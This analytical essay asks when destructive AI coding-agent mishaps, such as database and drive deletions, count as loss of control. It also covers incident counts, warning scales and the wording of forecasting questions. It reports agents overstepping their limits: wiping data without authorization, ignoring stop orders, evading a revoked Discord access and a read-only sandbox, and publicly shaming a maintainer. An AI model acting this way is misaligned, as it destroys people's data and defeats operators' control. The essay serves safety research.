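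Two real cases also differed in whether the data could be recovered. Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos belonging to a venture capitalist named Davidov, bypassing the computer's trash folder. Ordinary recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped restore the photos through an iCloud feature, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes five hours of failed recovery attempts. Git still had most of the project files, but the user made other backups by hand to keep files off the cloud, and the latest was six weeks old. The user's preference for privacy, which had nothing to do with the agent's behavior, made the loss worse.

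Counting only permanent losses would also distort comparisons over time. Suppose that an agent deletes live data at 100 firms a year, and 80 of them have working backups. The other 20 cases would count as losses of control. If hosting companies then introduce automatic backups and 95 of the 100 firms can recover, the count falls to 5, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

One reply is that backups aren't a matter of luck. The first firm paid for its backup and tested it, and being able to put things right may be part of being in control. The definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which uses the operator's ability to revert the outcome as a test, fits this view. But a backup protects a firm equally well against a fire in the server room, so it gives the firm more control over its data, not over the agent.

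Another reply is to judge the deletion by what people could have recovered at the moment the agent acted, whether or not they later did. This removes some of the luck, because the verdict no longer depends on how quickly a support team answers or whether a victim knows whom to ask. Railway's off-site copies existed when the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, so the damage was reversible even though Crane spent the weekend believing it wasn't. But the verdict still differs between the two firms, because one had a backup before the agent acted and the other didn't.

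Judging the agent by whether it checked before acting does treat the two firms alike. An agent that deletes a table without checking whether it is live or has a copy is equally careless at both. Reviewers can often tell from the logs whether an agent checked, because checking usually takes a command. A standard Windows directory listing labels junctions, so the agent with the mirror could probably have found them before running its script. In another forum post, *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user shows the agent reasoning that a build folder "may not have been fully cleared". According to the user, the agent began deleting on that assumption alone and even removed a library it was about to use.

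This is the best of the three replies, but it doesn't address whether people could still stop the agent. A careful agent can confirm that a backup exists, delete the original, and then find that the backup is unusable, as Mastiff's apparently was. An agent can also skip the check and delete something nobody needed. Checking is a good test of whether the agent acted responsibly, and developers should want to know how often their agents skip it.

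### When there is no time to intervene

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the user whose C drive was wiped says the files disappeared in two or three. Nobody could have read and understood a message from the agent and reacted in that time. The agent was arguably out of control for those few seconds, even though it was easy to stop before and after.

How much a quick reaction would have helped depends on the command. The script that went through the junctions deleted about 540 files a second. If that rate was steady, the developer could have prevented about 90% of the deletions by killing the script after 10 seconds. The PocketOS agent deleted the whole volume with a single request. Once Railway's system had accepted that request, closing Cursor would not have stopped the deletion.

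PocketOS's chance to exercise control came before the command ran. A user can require approval for each command, and the workaround suggested on the D drive thread was to turn off Cursor's auto-run mode so that the agent asks first. A manager who lets an assistant send letters unread hasn't lost control of the assistant when a bad letter goes out, because the manager chose not to check and can start checking tomorrow. Control in these deletions is likewise usually better described as never exercised than as lost.

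An approval prompt helps only if the person reading it can see the danger. In the mirror case, a prompt might have shown a reasonable-looking cleanup script without indicating that 614 of the folders were links to live files. And if a company runs thousands of agents that each issue hundreds of commands, its staff can't review them all, even if the settings let them. They could still switch the agents off, but only after the harm. People in that position have given up a good deal of control in practice, even though no agent has resisted them.

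A slow deletion doesn't guarantee a chance to intervene either. Saw_Moe, writing on Google's developer forum, quotes a message in which the agent reported that one of its delete commands had been running for more than 16 minutes and had erased a week's work. Anyone who knew the command was running would have had plenty of time to stop it. The 16-minute figure comes from the agent, so it may be wrong.

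### When the order to stop has no effect

Summer Yue noticed in time, but her OpenClaw agent kept issuing commands despite her orders to stop, and she had to end the program at the computer. The episode wasn't much longer than the 103 seconds in which the other developer lost 48,218 files, but it is much better evidence about control because she tried to stop the agent and it ignored her orders. At PocketOS, there is no sign that anyone tried to intervene before the deletion was over.

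This remains true even if Yue could have restored every email, or if the harness simply held her messages back, because her normal means of directing the agent had still failed.

Someone who wants to stop an agent can usually tell it to stop, close the program, cancel its credentials or switch off the machine. Yue's first method failed, but she regained control with her second after roughly a run across the house. If the agent had started again elsewhere after she closed it, or had used a second set of credentials after she canceled the first, regaining control would have been much harder. The number of methods that fail, not the number of lost files, is a rough guide to how close an incident comes to an irrecoverable loss of control.

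### What each definition requires

The published definitions differ in which kind of irreversibility they require, if any. Stix and colleagues quote three more definitions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, uses the same condition as the first International AI Safety Report, "no clear path to regaining control". The Gladstone Action Plan describes an AI system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety refers to systems outside of anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks, but does not specify whether people could regain control.

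| Definition | Irreversible damage | Irrecoverable control |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025; Singapore Consensus | Not required | Required, in the sense of no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not required | Required, or extremely costly to recover |
| Gladstone Action Plan | Not required | Required; all efforts at containment fail |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Not required | Unclear |
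| Huang and colleagues | Required | The loss of control must last, but need not be permanent |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Required; the operator can't revert the outcome | Not required, though the introduction mentions returning the system to a safe state |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss of control | Required | Required |
| Stix and colleagues, bounded loss of control | Not required | Not required, but containment must be difficult |
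| EU AI Act, serious incident | Only for disruption of critical infrastructure | Not required |
| European code of practice; RAND; Hawley-Blumenthal bill; California's SB 53; Ying and colleagues | Not required | Not required |

No definition in the table counts irreversible damage alone as loss of control. The definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues comes closest, but it also requires the AI system to diverge from its authorized constraints. If nobody ever recovers the 48,218 files, that case would arguably meet this definition, even though the agent stopped and reported the damage itself.

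Requiring irreversible damage also excludes cases that a definition of loss of control ought to include. The agent that keeps changing the shop's prices would not qualify under Huang and colleagues' definition as long as the staff could correct the prices each night, even though nobody can stop it. The staff should ask for help before it does something they can't correct.

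## How often such accidents happen and whether they foreshadow larger ones

Most of the mishaps described so far became public because a victim posted about them or someone talked to a newspaper. Several organizations have tried to count such events more systematically, but their totals for AI agents in ordinary use range from one to more than 1,600, largely because they looked for different things in different places.

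### 698 incidents on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers don't share. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. People often post screenshots on X when an agent alarms them, and the team narrowed these posts down in four steps:

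1. It collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word linked to scheming or to shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap AI model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant. It had orders to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
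4. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot of behavior that is better explained by scheming, or something related to it, than by ordinary error. The evidence can still be partial, the behavior minor, or the source slightly doubtful. The team told the model to treat a case as a mundane error when in doubt, and to pick the lower score when unsure between two. Even so, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so the team would have reported only 182 if it had set the threshold at 6.

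The team checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, so it applies the rules about as consistently as a person does. But the experts also saw only the posts, so the test doesn't measure how often a post was misleading.

"Scheming-related" is also much broader than scheming. A single action against the user's intentions can qualify even if the agent hid nothing, so the collection includes destructive mishaps such as Grigorev's Terraform deletion. In another case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased the whole D drive, including years of photographs and client work. The team doesn't say how many of the 698 cases involved destroyed data. Some of the harm isn't accidental in the sense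 used here because an attacker was involved, as when somebody talked an agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency.

The rule about mundane errors doesn't seem to have worked perfectly. Grigorev's deletion, for example, came from a mix-up over a state file. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions or consequences might explain the database deletions better than a hidden goal would. A post written in the first hours after an incident often doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

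### What rose, and what may have caused it

The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't easily explain the whole increase.

Wider use might explain the increase in reports. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, came out in November 2025, and several companies released new coding models before March. Reporting habits may also have changed, for example if people became better at posting convincing screenshots. The team lists both as possible causes, along with more capable models and a greater inclination to misbehave, but its data can't show how much each contributed.

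The Centre continues the monitoring through its Loss of Control Observatory, which logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), another of the monitor's automatic summaries, repeats the July figure. But the July total was about the same as the 319 cases recorded in the month to 12 March. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026. If that covers January to July, the average was about 230 a month, so June was below average and part of the July increase was a return to the usual level.

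The 698 events are called "scheming-related incidents" in the text of the original study and "misalignment incidents" in its graphs, while the Observatory and the headlines use "loss of control". One of the Observatory's cases is an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The removal was unauthorized and unfair to the stranger, but it isn't loss of control in the narrow sense defended earlier.

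### Why one audit found a single case in deployment

Bouke audited 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Bouke lists the only one from deployment as a production database deletion in July 2025, which is almost certainly the Replit incident.

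Bouke's 22 incidents don't show that agents rarely cause trouble outside laboratories. Bouke included an incident only if the developer, an evaluator, a government body or a regulator had reported on it, and used press coverage only for background. A company that tests its own agent has the logs and can publish them. When a small firm loses its database, the account usually comes from the victim, as it did with Crane and Grigorev, and a victim's account doesn't qualify. Amazon's statement about Kiro might have qualified, since Amazon makes the agent, but the case isn't among the 22.

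The Centre's team, by contrast, tried to exclude tests and experiments. The two collections therefore barely overlap, and neither can show what share of accidents happens to ordinary users.

Bouke's rules also help explain why the agent's action took effect outside its authorized scope in 20 of the 22 cases. Developers have less reason to publish a report about an attempt that their software blocked. Bouke points out that a report written after the damage records the successful attempt but not how many came before it.

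Other collections have different gaps. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026, less than half the number the Observatory logged in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database. They attribute this to its reliance on news stories, which favor dramatic events.

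The security company Cyera advertises 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker (*Agent-Inflicted Damage*). This appears closer to a count of destructive mishaps than any of the other figures. But Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, and the total alone doesn't show how it chose the cases or whether it counted any twice. The number is useful as a starting point for someone prepared to check each case against what the victims and companies have published.

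### Incidents per what?

None of these counts comes with the number of agent runs. Three hundred incidents in July 2026 would be 3 per million runs if people ran agents 100 million times that month, but 300 per million if they ran them a million times. If use had doubled since June, incidents would have roughly doubled even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how inclined a model is to scheme from posts on X, because the posts don't show how often the model could have schemed and didn't.

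Developers can better estimate how often accidents happen, at least for their own systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs for unauthorized access to outside organizations and found six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate applies to security tests, not to customers' databases. Bouke's proposed checklist for incident reports includes useful details such as dates, the number of agents and whether the agent had a way to stop. It omits the number of similar runs that went well, which a victim usually couldn't provide.

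The number of incidents is also uncertain, because employees may not be allowed to post their employer's logs and users may not notice that an agent misled them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. If so, mistakes that an agent hides well are less likely to appear in these collections.

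### The same habits with more access

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm they found as limited, minor or easy to undo. They worry about what the same behavior would do elsewhere, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents in ordinary use sometimes ignore instructions, get around safeguards or mislead people in order to finish a task.
2. The harm this does depends on what the agent can reach.
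3. Companies will give agents access to more important systems.
4. So agents with the same habits will do more harm.

The Antigravity case supports the second premise. The agent erased one person's drive because that was what it had access to, and the same misunderstanding in a hospital's records system could endanger patients.

The assumption that the habits and safeguards will stay the same is the weak point. Developers replace their models every few months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report that newer ones are less likely to take destructive actions or ignore constraints. Operators can also add safeguards as they extend access, as Railway did when it delayed deletions. However, companies may respond to more reliable agents by trusting them with more, which could make mistakes rarer but more damaging.

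Even if the argument is right, it predicts bigger accidents, which needn't involve any loss of control. Better evidence about future control comes from incidents in which an agent got around a restriction. The Centre's collection has several, each based on a user's post:

- An operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting.
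- Google's Gemini, in a mode that allowed it only to plan, reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files.
- OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in a read-only sandbox, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file.

None of these is known to have destroyed any data. The only incident to score 8 did not destroy any either. In that incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected the code. These four would be near the bottom of a ranking of the 698 incidents by damage, but they are more informative about control than a wiped drive is.

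### The Institute's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, created an early-warning scale modeled on terrorism threat levels. They list seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. The level depends on where these signs appear and how they combine.

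| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or live use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in live use; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
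| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

Destructive mishaps are hard to place on the scale. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, which resembles unauthorized acquisition of resources. The agent that wiped the Supabase database used access it already had and misunderstood a command, so it doesn't clearly show any of the seven signs. If such deletions count, they have happened in enough places to suggest Level 3 and have caused measurable harm, which the scale lists under Level 4.

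The original report took no position on the current level. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents, in which agents left test environments or acted against outsiders without authorization, at Level 2. Yet by its own analysis, one incident combined unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The scale lists two such signs in the same system under Level 3 and three in a single case under Level 4. The Institute may have required a case to meet several of a level's conditions, and this one caused no known harm. But the scale joins its conditions with "and/or", so careful readers could assign the same case different levels.

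The scale also has the same problem as the counts. "Isolated" and "widespread" describe how many incidents there are, so the level could rise just because more people use agents.

### Small accidents and large ones

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their work to near-miss reporting in aviation, which can reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone dies. Safety scientists have long used and disputed this comparison.

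In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid and often concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also prevent the deaths at the top. Critics replied that this works only when the small and large accidents have the same causes.

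BP's oil refinery in Texas City is the standard example. Its record on personal injuries, such as those from falls, had been improving, and managers took this as a sign that the plant was safe. In March 2005 workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people. Preventing falls does nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. Flammable vapor had escaped from the same kind of vent several times in the previous decade. Those near misses were real warnings because they had the same cause as the disaster, but counting falls had drawn attention away from them.

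The same test can be applied to coding agents one cause at a time. A deletion that begins with a wrong guess about which database is live is a good warning of a larger deletion with the same cause, but a poor warning of an agent copying itself to another server to avoid a shutdown, which would need different abilities and a different inclination. Yue's unanswered orders to stop are more relevant to an agent avoiding shutdown, even though only her email was at risk.

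Small accidents can also make large ones less likely, because people learn from them. Replit separated its databases after Lemkin's complaint, and Prisma changed its reset command to require explicit confirmation when it detects an AI agent. A pyramid with a fixed ratio of small to large accidents does not account for this learning.

### A forecast from zero cases

Forecasters who don't trust small accidents as evidence could count only large ones, but there don't seem to have been any in the 16 months from the Replit deletion in July 2025 to November 2026. None of the mishaps described here is known to have cost anywhere near $100 million, and the highest rough estimate was $1.2 million. Some firms may have kept larger losses quiet.

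Suppose that such mishaps happen independently, at a steady average of λ per month. The chance of seeing none in 16 months is then e^(−16λ), where e is about 2.718. This chance is 5% when λ is about 3/16, or 0.19 a month, and smaller at any higher rate, so 3/16 is the 95% upper bound on λ.

At that rate, the next 12 months would bring 12 × 3/16 = 2.25 such mishaps on average, and the chance of at least one would be:

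1 − exp(−2.25) ≈ 89%

A record of 16 months without a $100 million mishap is consistent with a rate high enough to make one likely, but also with a rate of almost zero.

To get a single forecast, a forecaster has to add a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before looking at the record. If the prior gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(*k* − 1), the chance of at least one mishap in the next 12 months is:

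1 − (16/28)^*k*

The 28 is the 16 months observed plus the 12 to come. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is designed to add little information and has a *k* of 0.5.

| Prior | *k* | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 1 | 43% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 24% |
| Low rates strongly favored | 0.1 | 5% |

Every row uses the same record, so the differences between rows come entirely from the prior. It would take about 28 years without a $100 million mishap to lower the upper bound on the probability of one in the following year to 10%.

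The calculation also assumes that next year will be like the last 16 months. If people run agents three times as often, at the same risk per run, the Jeffreys forecast rises from 24% to 45%. If use stays the same and better safeguards halve the risk per run, the forecast falls to 15%. Both changes could happen at once, and nobody outside the companies can measure either without knowing the number of runs.

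Smaller accidents would help predict large ones if anyone knew how often accidents become large. If agents cause ten mishaps a year that each cost more than $1 million, and one in ten of these exceeds $100 million, the chance of at least one that large within a year is about 63%. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 1%. Nobody can tell from the known mishaps which ratio is closer to the truth, because the victims have rarely published their losses.

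## Writing a forecasting question that can settle these cases

A mishap that costs more than $100 million is easy to define. But forecasting questions often add a vaguer condition, such as "loss of control", and the answer can then depend on the wording as much as on the accident.

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. The person who writes a question usually also decides the answer. A much larger accident of the same kind as the Replit and PocketOS deletions could settle three Manifold questions. To test their wording, suppose an accident like Lemkin's happens to a big company. An agent working under a code freeze empties the company's only database, which developers and customers share, and the company loses $2 billion.

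### Three questions a deletion could decide

Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents in 2026 that cause more than $100 million in damage. Its probability rose from 22% on 19 April 2026 to 25% by 9 May. The question was still open then and closes on 31 December.

An AI wrote the description, according to a note on the page. The description counts an event as loss of control if an AI system does something its developers didn't intend, escapes human supervision, or does harm by acting on its own. The $2 billion deletion easily meets this definition, but the question could still resolve either way because of its exclusions. The answer is no if the system "was operating as designed (even if harmful)" or if the damage comes from human misuse. Replit had designed its agent to run database commands and had given the app only one database to run them on,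 so in a sense the agent operated as designed. Masad's statement that the deletion should never be possible suggests that it didn't. The background notes add to the ambiguity by contrasting "true loss of control" with poor design, since a shared database is poor design.

Traders also seem to read it differently. One commented that a $100 million loss of control is hard to imagine unless the system could also "root itself permanently in some unsecured servers". Knight Capital lost more than four times that amount in 45 minutes with software that could not do that. The commenter is apparently using the narrow meaning, and would bet No at a price where a literal reader would bet Yes.

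Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is a better question because it avoids the phrase "loss of control". It resolves yes if a company worth over $10 billion suffers more than $1 billion in damage, goes bankrupt or loses half its market value because of an agent that its own people started without meaning harm. Its example is a Claude Code agent that "ends up irrecoverably deleting an important database". It doesn't matter how closely the agent followed its instructions, so nobody would have to find out whether the code freeze was still in its context. The $2 billion deletion would almost certainly count.

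Some gaps remain. After a trader asked about bugs in code written by Claude, the author added a condition that damage from code counts if the agent deployed it by itself, but not if a person approved it. The condition doesn't settle whether damage counts when a person approves a single command, as Grigorev did. A vendor's losses are also hard to classify. If Replit's agent had wiped thousands of customers' databases and Replit's value had collapsed, the customers, not Replit's staff, would have started the agents.

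On 19 April 2026, this question stood at 21%, one point below the $100 million question, although it requires ten times the damage and a very large victim. Traders may have expected the words "loss of control" to exclude most accidents. Or the price may mean little, since only seven people had traded.

The oldest of the three is Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 lost lives, which counts each death as $10 million. The incident must result directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and must be one that would not have happened without the AI. "A traditional software bug does not count", and losses from several incidents cannot be added together.

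In the $2 billion case the agent chose the command, but the damage also depended on ordinary software that used the same database for development and live use. The deletion of the Supabase project is even harder to classify, because Prisma's tool wiped whatever database it was given without asking for confirmation. The comments by the question's author lean toward yes. If people failed to check on an AI when a contract required them to, the author would call that "a clear YES", but would hesitate to blame the AI for a bug that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted. For borderline events the author first planned to mark the year N/A, which cancels the bets. A trader objected that this would take back profits people had already made, and the author promised to aim for a definite answer.

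Manifold showed these probabilities four days after Lemkin reported his deletion, and lower ones for the first two years by the end of October:

| Incident by the end of | 22 July 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

The drop for 2025 is about what one would expect as the year runs out. If nothing happens in 2025, the July prices imply a chance of (34 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 22%, for 2026, and the October prices imply (25 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 18%. Two snapshots aren't enough to tell whether the Replit deletion affected these prices.

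### Loose words and impossible ones

Looser wording produces much higher probabilities. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89% in July 2025. It covers any leading AI system that causes or attempts "significant harm" without having been trained to, and its author promised to interpret attempts liberally. A chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates would count. It is unclear whether an emptied contact database would count as significant harm.

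The opposite problem appears in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a list of possible events with a separate probability for each. It counts "important data deletion in production environment" as a cybersecurity incident, with no minimum cost, and the Replit deletion seems to fit. The options about misaligned agents, though, require someone to show unambiguously that the AI system acted "maliciously and intentionally". An apology about panicking wouldn't be enough, and it's hard to think of a document that would be. One trader, WilliamGunn, predicted that nothing would ever meet that standard and suggested the more honest wording "Will I believe that...".

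Edge cases like these are common. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. Under its rules, he would count as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, so being stuck in an elevator for half an hour might qualify. With thousands of markets resolving each month, at least one is likely to depend on such a trivial event.

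Leaving doubtful cases to someone's discretion doesn't end disputes either. The law firm Steptoe describes one at Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet real money. Kalshi used a discretion clause to settle an unclear question partway between yes and no. One trader who had bet on yes complained to the federal regulator and sought about $3,700. The regulator distanced itself from the dispute, noting that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks.

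Another approach is to rely on public opinion. The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about 1%, and it resolved no in January 2025, so nobody had to decide what "widely attributed" means. Relying on public opinion would work poorly for deletions. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* and a Tom's Hardware article both mentioned an AI agent in the headline, but Tom's Hardware also reported that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor".

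### If a person approved the command

Whether Grigorev's deletion counts depends on how a question treats human approval. He let the agent run "destroy", believing it would remove only duplicates. In a question copied in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini assigns the fault to a human engineer who works with a fallible AI system and signs off on the result. By analogy, the deletion would be Grigorev's fault alone. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths excludes incidents in which operators knew the risks and ignored them. That would also exclude Grigorev's deletion, because the agent had advised him to keep his two projects apart.

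Both rules make sense for assigning blame, but a question about control should record when the agent does something nobody decided on, whether or not the operator is at fault. It seems better to ask what the person knowingly approved, which in Grigorev's case was only the removal of duplicates.

### Rules for all three drafts

The three drafts below share these rules:

1. The event begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027. A public source describes it by 31 March 2028, and a panel decides by 30 April 2028.
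2. An AI model that issues its own commands destroys or alters data, or disrupts a service, that its operator wanted kept. The system is in real use, not in a test, and no attacker causes the event.
3. An action is authorized only if someone entitled to decide requested or approved it, and only for the effects that this person could reasonably see in advance. Broad credentials and switched-off permission prompts don't authorize anything by themselves.
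4. The panel seeks three records: the instruction log, meaning the exact text the model received before the harmful command; the action log, meaning the commands with their times; and the recovery outcome, meaning a statement of what came back, made at least 30 days after the event.
5. Acceptable sources are the victim, the operator, the AI developer, the hosting company, a regulator and a court. A news report counts for the records and statements it reproduces. An agent's later explanation doesn't count as evidence of what instructions it had.
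6. Three people named in advance, none of whom bets on the question, decide by majority whether each condition is more likely than not to hold. They answer "cannot be determined" when a record they need is missing, and publish their reasons. The question resolves yes if at least one incident earns a yes, and otherwise no.

The three extra months allow for slow reporting. According to Atherton, the delay between an event and its entry in the AI Incident Database varies considerably. Summer Yue's case is dated 23 February 2026, but the database added it between May and July. Incident databases are good for finding cases but shouldn't be used to decide them, since the OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS still lists data loss that Railway, the hosting company, repaired. The panel needs statements like Railway's confirmation to Live Science that it had restored the data.

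News reports are also unreliable about what instructions an agent was given. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that the PocketOS agent ignored a safeguard against taking "destructive" or "irreversible" actions without explicit permission, but the rule the agent quoted covered only git commands. A panel relying on the article would find that the agent had broken an explicit rule, which would be harder to conclude from the rule's text.

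### The three versions

The broad version:

> Will an AI agent cause a destructive effect in 2027 through an action that nobody had authorized? Any amount of damage counts, even if somebody restores everything.

The middle version:

> Will an event that satisfies the broad version also satisfy both of these conditions?
>
> (a) When the model issued the command, its input contained an instruction that forbade the action, or a class of actions that plainly includes it, and nobody had lifted that instruction. The panel can answer yes only if it has the relevant part of the instruction log.
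>
> (b) The event killed or seriously injured someone, kept at least 100 people from using a service or their records for more than 24 hours, or cost the operator and its customers at least $100,000 in total.

The strict version:

> Will an event that satisfies the broad version also include at least 30 minutes during which authorized people tried to stop or redirect the agent and failed? The period starts with their first attempt. Before it ends, they must have tried at least two of the following: telling the agent to stop, ending the program, canceling its credentials, and switching off the machine. The agent itself must still be acting against their orders at the end of the period.

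An agent that still has the order but mistakes production for staging would satisfy condition (a), which doesn't require defiance. Asking the panel to decide what the model recognized would add a condition that the public evidence has rarely settled.

The strict version is close to the short definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), in which an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". It requires no minimum amount of damage, so an agent that keeps changing a shop's prices qualifies even if the staff correct the prices every night.

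Thirty minutes is a judgment call. It's much longer than it takes to run across a house to a computer, but short enough to include an agent that behaved like Knight's software. The two-method rule is meant to exclude cases like Lemkin's. He complained for a day that his agent ignored code freezes, but he could have closed the program at any time. The broad version wouldn't count an agent that copied itself to a rented server and damaged nothing, so anyone mainly worried about that would need a separate question.

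### Six incidents under the three versions

The table treats each incident as if it had happened in 2027.

| Incident | Broad | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | No; the damage was too small | No; Lemkin could close the program |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Yes, on Yue's account | No; it affected one person's mailbox | No; Yue ended the program within minutes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Cannot be determined; no instruction log, and the project's rules are unpublished | No; no sign that anyone tried to stop it in time |
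| Supabase project, July 2026 | Yes | No; no reported instruction, and a small loss | No; the agent stopped by itself |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Yes, on the developer's account | Cannot be determined; no instruction log and no figure for the loss | No; the script ended after 103 seconds |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | No; TV4 found no AI involvement | No | No |

Replit gets a clear no in the middle column even though nobody knows whether the freeze was still in the model's context. A question that requires several conditions resolves no if any one of them definitely fails, so the missing log doesn't matter in this case. PocketOS probably did reach the damage threshold, because rental firms went well over 24 hours without their recent bookings, so its result depends on the missing log.

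None of the cases resolves yes under the middle version, partly because of how agents behave and partly because of what gets published. Forecasters have to allow for both. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a qualifying event but only a 20% chance that anybody publishes the log should forecast 12% (60% × 20%). The panel could accept weaker evidence, such as a screenshot that shows the order a few lines above the command. This would raise the chance that sufficient evidence is published, at the risk of counting agents whose harness had already dropped the order from their context.

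### All three, any one, or points

A question can also combine scale, defiance and irreversibility directly. In the next table, an incident meets the scale criterion if it reaches the middle version's damage threshold, the defiance criterion if it meets all five conditions from the invented shop's defiant agent, and the irreversibility criterion if some data is permanently lost. "Unclear" means "cannot be determined". Under the points rule, each criterion is worth one point and an incident needs at least two points to count. The table omits the TV season because no agent seems to have been involved.

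| Incident | Scale | Defiance | Irreversible damage | All three | Any one | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No |
| OpenClaw | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| PocketOS | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Supabase project | No | No | Probably, in part | No | Yes | No |
| 48,218 files | Unclear | No | Probably | No | Yes | Unclear |

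Requiring all three gives a firm no in every case, despite the gaps in the evidence. Accepting any one gives some odd results. Antipov reports that backups restored only part of the Supabase project's data, and that the developer also used other sources. A few reviews on a hobby website may be permanently lost, and under this rule that would make the deletion a loss of control. The points rule leaves three of the five cases unclear, because a single unknown can change the result.

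The forecast depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of mishaps are large enough, 5% involve defiance and 20% do irreversible damage, and that these traits are independent. Suppose also that the panel examines 20 mishaps in a year.

| Rule | Share of mishaps that qualify | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 2% |
| At least two | 3.3% | 49% |
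| Any one | 31.6% | over 99.9% |

Three forecasters could therefore agree about everything agents will do next year and still answer 2%, 49% and 99.9%. The criteria are probably somewhat correlated in practice, since a permanent loss is usually also an expensive one. That would raise the 2% and lower the 99.9%, but they would remain far apart.

None of these rules depends on whether anyone could stop the agent, so the one that keeps changing prices might score zero points, while one that mistakenly deletes a large firm's only copy of its records and then stops scores two. Anyone using points in a question about control should first require that people tried and failed to stop the agent, and then use points to rank the remaining cases.

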